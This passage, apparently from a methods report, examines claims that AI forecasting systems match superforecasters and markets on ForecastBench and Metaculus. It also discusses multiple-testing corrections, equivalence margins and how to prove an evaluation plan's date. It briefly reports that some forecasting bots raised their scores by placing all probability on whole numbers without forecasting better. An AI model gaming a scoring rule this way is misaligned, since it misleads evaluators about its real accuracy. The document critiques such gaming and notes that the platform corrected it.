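Phan and colleagues didn't apply the correction to the crowd, which might have gained from it too. With no correction on either side, the crowd wins. The result also failed to hold up in an informal check on other questions, and news articles with the wrong dates may have leaked some answers. By then the claim had spread widely. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reports that a Twitter thread announcing it had over half a million views within two days. (FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems itself and says that it has a conflict of interest.)

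Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, claimed more carefully that their system came close to the crowd but did worse on 914 test questions. The system searched for news, reasoned about it and combined several forecasts. They then looked at cases where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecast came early in the question's life, or the system had found at least five relevant articles.

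| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Early forecasts | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Five or more articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three criteria | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system beat the crowd in two of the subsets, but mainly where the crowd knew almost nothing, and there it scored only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Judging from the first two rows, the crowd scored roughly 0.05 and the system roughly 0.12 when the crowd was more confident. The 0.007 lead in the last row is only about one standard error (0.006, if the errors in the two scores are independent), and Halawi and colleagues say that their standard errors are probably too low.

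An evaluator could apply all three criteria before knowing the outcome, so the criteria don't select for correct answers. Whether they were chosen late depends on which data suggested them. Halawi and colleagues had 840 separate validation questions for tuning the system. The criteria would support a fair but narrow claim if they were found on those questions and then applied once to the test set, but not if they were found by searching the test scores.

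The paper also compares the crowd's forecasts with the average of the crowd's and the system's, which may be more useful to someone who already has the crowd's forecast. That average scored 0.146 on all questions, slightly better than the crowd alone. Averaging in a system's forecasts can therefore help even when the system is less accurate than the crowd.

Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reported that a group of language models was equivalent to a human crowd. It was the only one of the early papers to report preregistering its analysis, according to *Forecasting with LLMs*. But an equivalence result is hard to interpret without the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a tie. Psychologists often treat half a standard deviation as a medium-sized effect. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a margin of half a standard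 deviation is 0.1 Brier points, more than three times the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

### How ForecastBench compares different sets of questions

ForecastBench is the main public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the version introduced in October 2025, which asks 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions every two weeks. A dataset question might ask whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen a year later. The market questions come from forecasting platforms, and one asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives the two types of question equal weight.

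The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and today's systems answer new ones, so raw Brier scores aren't comparable. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose that an event happens after the market gave it 60% and a system gave it 70%. The system's adjusted score is

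(0.7 − 1)² − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07.

A negative score means that the system beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' scores. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. Suppose system A scores 0.10 on an easy question and 0.30 on a hard one, while system B answers only the easy question and scores 0.05. The method rates B as 0.05 better than A and gives B no advantage for skipping the hard question. With many forecasters, it estimates all the forecaster and question numbers together.

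These adjustments make comparison possible, but they add assumptions. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. On market questions, the method assumes that markets are equally accurate in every period. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the superforecasters were compared with less accurate markets, and their adjusted score overstates their skill.

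New systems wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, because early scores are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone, typically after about ten days. The market rankings still change after 50 days. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites the organizers' finding that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter at that point stay there.

### The parity claim

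In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

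The institute cautioned that the extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts grows less reliable with time, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve. It also said the results are more consistent with AI systems matching human forecasters than with AI systems being ahead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had stronger objections. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment also argued that some "market questions" could be answered by looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

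A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post had complained of the opposite bias, that the comparison favors humans. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, and a median is typically more accurate than any one member's forecast. On this view, a single model should be compared with a single person, or a group of models with the group. Cassi's system combines several models, so the complaint applies less to it.

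The superforecasters' market score depends on few questions. Dominus, a pseudonymous author who recalculated the scores from the public data in August 2026, counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. The market and dataset halves of the overall score have equal weight, so each market question affects it about nine times as much as a dataset question.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. A search in early December found no results from it.

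### When the system can see the price

ForecastBench shows participants a market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't explore whether newer systems' forecasts also closely followed the market prices.

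The benchmark's organizers run their own simple models with and without the market price, and Dominus compared 30 pairs of these runs. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price unchanged. A participant who looked up the newer price on the due date and copied that would score 72.3.

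Cassi's system uses the market price, but it scores 76.6, so it isn't merely copying that price. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes an earlier version in which a model reviewed any forecast that differed greatly from the market, which improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters, who score 75.6, also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

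If forecasters can see the market price, a comparison with the market measures what they add to it. Hiding the price tests whether they can forecast without it, but the price is hard to hide from a system that searches the web. Both tests are reasonable, and they can produce very different rankings, so the evaluator should choose one before collecting forecasts.

The Financial Times ran a backtest of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so their Brier score was about 0.006 better than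 that of a 92% forecast. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so this is a small test.

### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. A separate 5% test for each would produce some winners by luck. To limit this, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false findings among all findings to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one, in position k, that is no larger than

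5% × k ÷ 527.

That entry and every entry before it count as findings. The procedure found 442 entries that were worse than the market and none that were better. Cassi's system had the smallest p-value for beating the market, 0.004, but the limit for the first position is about 0.0001. A p-value of 0.004 would have passed only if about 42 other entries had p-values at least that small.

The adjusted scores in the test use the price on the due date, although Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days more recent and its Brier score was 0.008 better, so an entry that copied the shown price could fail the test. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the due-date price, and 204, still a majority, scored no better than the shown price.

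The result for the best entries depends on how many tests the evaluator counts. Without the correction for multiple tests, both Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference from the beginning, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high rank using some of the same resolved questions. A cleaner test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

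Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who anticipated that, with enough entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. An evaluator can address this by naming the entries for the main comparison in advance and correcting for the number of entries in any wider search.

### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed fixed

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 hadn't changed.

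The cause is the formula for the index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. It rose by 37% between April and August because the newer questions were harder for the market. Working backward from the published figures gives

April: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0561)) = 80.3  
August: 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) = 75.6.

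This drift means that index values from different dates can't be compared. Someone who compared Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would wrongly conclude that the humans were still ahead on market questions. The drift also shrinks the gaps between forecasters. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price fell from 4.0 points to 3.3.

The drift doesn't change the ranking on market questions on any given day, because everyone's index uses the same C. It doesn't affect the adjusted scores either, so it can't explain why Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. Publishing the adjusted scores beside the index would avoid the confusion.

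Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had, by chance, answered a favorable set of questions. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could have helped the superforecasters. Reweighting their questions to match the full pool changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006, in their favor.

### Teams and individuals at Metaculus

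Metaculus collects fresh human forecasts each season, which avoids Good Judgment's main objection to ForecastBench. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with a team of ten bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the tournament from January to April 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' answers. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

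The bots answered 327 questions, and the Pros answered a random 100 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 227 questions and put the top ten on the bot team. Ranking them on the shared 100 would have favored bots that got lucky on the same questions used to compare the team with the Pros. Metaculus ranked the bots after the tournament, but it had used this selection rule since early 2025.

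The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
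| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval follows from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for the summer score. A score of −0.26 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability only 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, which corresponds to a probability 11% lower. A headline could use either this team or the ten selected bots to represent "AI". The ten selected bots are the better match for ten selected Pros, while the full field shows how well an average of all the available bots performs. Enlarging a team seems to work better with people than with bots. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which a combination of all human forecasters consistently beat combinations of only the best five, ten or 30. Bots may gain less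 because many use the same underlying models and make the same mistakes.

In the spring's individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, even though the Pro and bot teams were almost level. In the summer, four Pros beat every bot.

The bots' results look better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck has a large effect on individual rankings.

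Differences in how people and bots enter forecasts can also affect the comparison. On questions with numerical answers, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. People couldn't do this because they draw their forecasts on a screen. When Metaculus discovered such questions, it converted them to a format that removes the advantage. This was a reasonable correction, but it changed the grading rule partway through.

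### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

In the last quarter of 2024, the Metaculus bots were not significantly worse than the Pros (p = 0.079), but two quarters later they suffered their worst defeat. The earlier result did not establish parity, because a test can miss a real difference if it has too few questions or if the scores vary too much. If evaluators treat a nonsignificant difference as parity, a weaker test makes parity easier to claim.

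To show equivalence, the evaluator sets a margin in advance and checks that the difference is reliably smaller. A standard method is to check whether the whole 90% interval for the difference is inside the margin. If it is, the evaluator can claim equivalence with at most a 5% chance of error. The 90% interval is about −4.3 to 1.8 for the spring and about −5.5 to 5.0 for the summer. With a margin of five points, only the spring result shows equivalence, even though the summer score is closer to zero. Neither result would pass with a margin of three points, and both would with ten, so an evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the intervals can choose whether to find equivalence.

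The margin should depend on how the forecasts will be used. Five points on this scale is the difference between giving the eventual outcome 60% and giving it 57%, and many users could ignore a difference that small. If the aim is to replace expensive human forecasts with cheap automated ones, the evaluator needs only the lower limit, because a system that is much better than people would be welcome.

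The same reasoning applies to ForecastBench, where Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Dominus's intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. A deficit of 0.020 would equal GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025, when the institute reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

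Later accounts leave out these qualifications. By November 2026, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, and he gave the July announcement as one of two examples.

The number of questions a test needs depends on its power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figure of about 1,400 predictions for a Brier difference of 0.01 assumes a particular amount of variation between questions. If two forecasters usually give similar probabilities, the gap between their scores varies less from question to question, and the test needs fewer questions.

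The superforecasters' 57 market questions are an example. The interval for their adjusted score implies a standard error of about 0.0086. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided 5% test, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or

2.8 × 0.0086 = 0.024.

At that level of variation, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 330 questions rather than 1,400. Detecting Phan and colleagues' 0.0018 lead over the crowd would still take about 10,000 questions, and they had 177. The evaluator should use earlier forecasts to estimate the variation before deciding how many questions to ask.

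Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. Most of the superforecasters' lead depended on Iowa, where they gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. He won, but if he had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

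### When new entries reorder old ones

Some leaderboards rank systems by their average place across several tests. Suppose system A beats system B on three tests and loses to it on two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then system C joins, finishing last on the three tests that A won and between B and A on the other two. A's average place becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

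| System | Places on the five tests | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A's forecasts nor B's have changed. An evaluator who decides late which systems to include can therefore put either A or B ahead without altering their scores. A developer who enters several versions of one system could do the same, even by accident.

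Metaculus's peer score compares each forecaster with the average of the others. If every bot answers every question, a newcomer changes the other bots' scores but not their order. If the bots answer different questions, a weak newcomer raises the scores of bots that answered the same questions it did, which can move them ahead of bots that didn't.

Missing answers also matter because Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a few questions. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut came fifth with an average of 18.3 points on 228 questions. Ranking the same top ten by average would have put it second.

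Difficulty adjustments can also depend on which systems take part. On its second leaderboard, for models without search or other tools, ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of market questions from the participants' scores. On its main leaderboard, it uses the market price instead. Dominus found that over five days in August, the difficulty estimates for all 2,987 market questions changed on the second leaderboard, while none changed on the main one.

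If the systems answer the same questions, comparing each one with a fixed reference forecast, such as the market price at a set time, prevents new entries from changing the order of existing ones. An evaluator who uses average ranks instead should close the list of systems before the outcomes are known, and can put later entries in a separate table.

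## Recording the rule before the outcomes: preregistration

An evaluator who settles every part of the grading rule before the outcomes exist may still be unable to prove it. Preregistration solves this problem by having the evaluator make a dated, unalterable record of the evaluation plan before anyone can see the results.

The record lets readers separate confirmatory results, which test something the evaluator named in advance, from exploratory ones, which the evaluator noticed in the data. Suppose the plan for a test of unemployment forecasts names the Brier score at three months as the main result, and the system turns out to be much better at one month. The one-month result is exploratory. It may be real, and the evaluator can make it the main result of the next test, but its p-value means little because some other horizon could have stood out instead.

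Preregistration also lets anyone who compares the report with the plan see changes, such as a switch of metrics halfway through, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 people in each group. They counted how often a researcher with some common freedoms would find at least one analysis that passed a 5% significance test.

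| Freedom | False positives |
|---|---|
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment and found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to the analysis, almost a year and a half younger than students who heard a different tune. To get this absurd result, they dropped a third song, adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, and checked the data after about every ten students.

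The simulation establishes what flexible analysis can do. Whether preregistration prevents it is harder to show, because most of the evidence consists of correlations.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large US heart trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome, two (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, such as the standard treatments that a new one had to beat. But 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and without registration, researchers could have presented some of those measures as the main outcome.

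Psychology shows a similar contrast between ordinary papers and registered reports, which a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect any data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of 152 ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. This is also a correlation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of having a plan. Many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate doubtful findings, though even among those that reported original studies, only about half were positive. Accepting papers before the results are known also keeps journals from rejecting them for null results.

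Registering a plan without that review may do much less. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that carried a journal's preregistration badge. The studies' researchers had followed their plan completely in two, disclosed every deviation in one, and disclosed no deviations in nine. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered plans and found an average of 5.4 undeclared extra outcomes per trial.

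Even specialists sometimes report analyses as preregistered when they were not. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that credited preregistration and other careful practices for unusually replicable results. One of the editors' reasons was that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, despite reporting that it had. Critics established this by comparing the paper with the original plans, which were available.

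### Can a plan rescue a bad measure?

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that it cannot. In their view, a prediction that follows only loosely from a theory is a poor test of that theory no matter when the researcher writes it down, and a theory strong enough to dictate both the prediction and the analysis leaves little to preregister. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform*, add the statistical argument that planning an invalid test does not make it valid, and that an unplanned analysis can be valid if the calculation properly accounts for how the data influenced the analysis.

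Supporters concede much of this. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn replied in 2021 that preregistration, like random assignment, is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science but is still very useful. Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, argues that the plan helps others judge how easily a claim could have failed its test. The record also provides information that Devezer and colleagues' alternative requires, because nobody can allow for the influence of the data without knowing what the researcher tried.

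The flu forecasting contests also used a bad measure that their organizers had chosen in advance, the multibin log score. But the argument about strong theories is weaker for forecast evaluations, because the claim that a system forecasts well doesn't determine which horizon, data release or metric to use. That leaves an evaluator with many choices to preregister.

### Plans for predictive models

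*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning. It illustrates the need for it with predictions of how often people will re-post a social media message. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few messages get that many. With the same data and the same kind of model, predictions of the number of re-posts explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and leave the second unreported.

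Their template has two parts. Before training a model, the researcher records the outcome to be predicted, the data, any exclusions, the metric and its threshold, and the baselines. After training but before touching the test data, the researcher records the final model, its settings, whether anyone has already seen the test data, and any changes to the first part. For a language-model forecaster, the first part would contain the grading rule, and the second would contain the exact model and prompt, which the developer may have tuned on old questions in the meantime.

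Hofman and colleagues gave six PhD students 90 minutes each to use the template on a survey about depression in teenagers. Several needed prompting to commit to one outcome or one way of handling missing answers, and some named a metric without saying how they would average it across categories. One student planned to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept the mean because it was in the plan.

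Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if the test score disappointed them. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, and two of them thought they could keep updating the preregistration. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show that the template makes scores more trustworthy, but it does show which details people leave out.

Earthquake forecasters have gone further by having other people test their forecasts. In a California competition, six participants submitted nine complete forecasts for the years 2006 to 2010. Each covered earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in 7,682 small cells on a map. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) Test*, report that 31 such earthquakes occurred, in 22 of the cells. Sixteen of the earthquakes could be associated with one large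 earthquake in northern Mexico, leaving about 15 separate events from five years of testing.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has run similar tests since 2007. Modelers give their software to a testing center, which runs it on new data and scores the forecasts automatically. The modelers can't adjust a forecast after an earthquake or quietly withdraw one that failed. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes four such centers on four continents.

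*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a faster version for electricity prices, demand and generation. For data that arrive every 15 minutes, models have 14 minutes to submit forecasts, and the platform rejects anything later. The platform also keeps every version of the data, so a researcher can reconstruct the data available to a model at the time, without later corrections. Evaluating unemployment forecasts requires the same kind of archive, because the official figures for past months change every year.

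### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration offers less protection when the data already exist, because the researcher may have tried the analysis before registering it. Language models make this easy, since anyone can change a prompt and rerun a study in minutes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward. The paper is about labeling texts, but backtests of forecasting systems have the same weakness.

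Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, a model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI, though presumably none were written by AI. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings, and counted a false effect if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

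They registered the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Across all the models they tested, false effects did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

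The 53% threshold is so low that coin tosses would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Some of the false effects may therefore be small fluctuations that would rarely repeat anyway. The published results for the diaries support this. Of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 reached the threshold (24%). A configuration that reached it on one model reached it on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), hardly more often than any other configuration.

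That still supports the method, because it means that searching for a favorable configuration on a current model barely helps with a later one. A researcher free to search could have found a false effect on 15 of the 18 models with usable results, while one who had to commit to a configuration beforehand would have succeeded about one time in four. The protection comes from the commitment, not from using a newer model, since four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one configuration.

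The median wait for a new model was about ten days. An evaluator running a backtest could also choose the grading rule first and then wait for a new model, since nobody can fit a rule to the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. However, a newer model's training data may include more of the outcomes, so waiting could reduce late choices but increase leakage.

### An electricity test with 44 amendments

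In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank that they fixed only part of their plan in advance. They asked whether a language model that reads the Australian market operator's notices can improve forecasts of price spikes, which they defined as the price in one of five regions rising above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

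| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | The test period begins |
| October 9, 10 and 12 | All five price spikes in the test period occur |
| October 13 | Lin and colleagues freeze the first version of the plan |
| October 16 | They add a third hypothesis |
| October 17 | The test period ends |
| October 18 | They freeze the final version, after 44 dated amendments |
| October 20 | They download the test data and score the forecasts |

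Every spike was therefore public before the first freeze. Lin and colleagues say that neither the first author, who directed the analyses, nor their software had read any prices from the test period before the final freeze. The only evidence for this is their word and their own records. They had planned to test future prices but switched to past ones to meet a deadline.

The amendments fixed programming errors, filled in details such as the number of random starting points, added analyses, changed the handling of market notices, and set out how to open the test data. Lin and colleagues wrote many of them after seeing results on the 2022–2024 data, which they used for development. The most important amendment added the third hypothesis, that the notices would improve forecasts 24 hours ahead, because the development data had shown an improvement of 1.65%. Researchers can legitimately find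 a hypothesis this way, as long as they test it on different data.

None of the hypotheses succeeded. The first, about forecasts one hour ahead, failed, with the Brier score worsening by 0.09%. Lin and colleagues didn't test the second because it depended on the first. The third showed a 0.37% improvement, with a 95% interval from a 9.74% worsening to a 1.39% improvement. The researchers had written down beforehand that they expected roughly these results. Someone who had looked at the prices first to get a favorable answer would probably have chosen different tests.

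Without a plan, the researchers could have emphasized more favorable results. In one exploratory comparison, the language model beat a simple set of rules for reading the notices by 1.82%, which met their criteria for "superior". Another, using differently trained models, showed a 2.07% improvement, also "superior". But leaving out New South Wales turned the 24-hour result into a significant loss of 3.28%. The plan had already marked these results as secondary, and all of them depend on at most five spikes.

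The plan also caused a problem. Its rule for interpreting any 24-hour improvement required Lin and colleagues to write that the improvement came mainly from recalibration, meaning that the probabilities better matched the overall frequency of spikes but didn't better identify when spikes would occur. The rule applied by a tiny margin, and grouping the forecasts differently reversed the result. Lin and colleagues printed the required sentence and added that the data couldn't support it. This is better than quietly dropping the rule, because readers can see both the commitment and the reason to doubt the conclusion it required.

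The test was also much too small. Lin and colleagues had projected 20 to 34 spikes but got five. They recommend basing the length of future tests of rare events on the expected number of events instead of the calendar.

### Proving the date

Lin and colleagues published hashes of their frozen files. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not when that was. An evaluator could write a plan in December, calculate its hash and label it "June".

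Proof of the date has to come from someone else.

| Method | Who vouches for the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash on the evaluator's own computer | The evaluator | Anyone can backdate it |
| Public code repository | The host, and anyone who saved a copy | The owner can rewrite the history |
| Public registry | The registry | Some plans stay private |
| Trusted timestamp | A timestamping service | The plan itself can stay secret |
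| Commit-and-reveal on a public ledger | Many independent computers | One person can open several accounts |

For each experiment in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) put the predictions, prompts and pass criteria in one file in a code repository and wrote the file's hash at the top. An automatic check recalculates the hash whenever somebody changes the repository and blocks the change if the result doesn't match the recorded hash. Zhang corrects mistakes in a plan by adding a new version with its own hash and leaving the old file in place.

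Storing a hash of the grading rule's file in a repository prevents accidental or silent edits. Anyone who changed both the file and its hash would leave a trace in the repository's history. But the repository's owner can replace that history, and its dates come from the contributor's own computer. The date becomes convincing when an outsider, such as a web archive, has saved a copy before the outcomes.

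Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted date each plan themselves, which makes them the easiest choice for most evaluators. However, a researcher could register ten different plans and later reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every plan public after a waiting period. An evaluator can remove most of the doubt by publishing the plan immediately.

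A trusted timestamp is useful when a plan has to stay secret at first, for example because it contains the test questions. The evaluator sends only the plan's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs both. When the evaluator later publishes the plan, anyone can check that it matches the signed hash. Here too, an evaluator could timestamp several plans and publish only one.

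Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, applies the same idea to individual forecasts. Before a deadline, each participant combines its forecasts with a long secret number, calculates a hash of the result and records the hash on a public ledger, a database copied across many computers. After the deadline, the participant reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and a program on the ledger checks them against the hash. Without the secret number, a rival could discover a forecast by hashing every possible value and looking for a match, because a probability in hundredths of a percent has only 10,001 possible values.

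The ledger also records when the grading rule was set, because the program that calculates the scores is public and fixed. Each participant gets one commitment per round, but someone could register under several addresses and advertise only the best result. The program also leaves out markets that have not resolved when it calculates the scores, so the time of scoring affects which questions count. The ledger does not guarantee that claims made elsewhere are accurate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write in their introduction that all their numerical results come from the ledger, but they explain in their results section that the scores come from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders.

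Detailed records don't prove when a forecast was made either. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, collected 8,736 forecasts from seven language models for the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. For each forecast they stored the scheduled and actual times, the prompt and its hash, the model version, the full response and any errors. These records make it easy to find out what happened, but the organizers keep them in their own database and hashed the final database after the tournament. To confirm that a forecast came before its match, a reader has to trust the organizers or find a copy that an outsider saved before the match.

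### A plan for the unemployment forecasts

Before writing a plan for monthly unemployment forecasts, the evaluator should check how much the test can show. Suppose that a rise and no rise are equally likely, that the system gives exactly the right probability, and that the reference forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points. The system's expected advantage in the Brier score is 0.15² = 0.0225. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage with a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator needs

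(2.487 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0225)² = 275 forecasts,

or almost 23 years of monthly ones. A two-year test can therefore only be a pilot, and the plan should admit it. An evaluator who wants a firm answer could use the same page for a much larger set of economic statistics.

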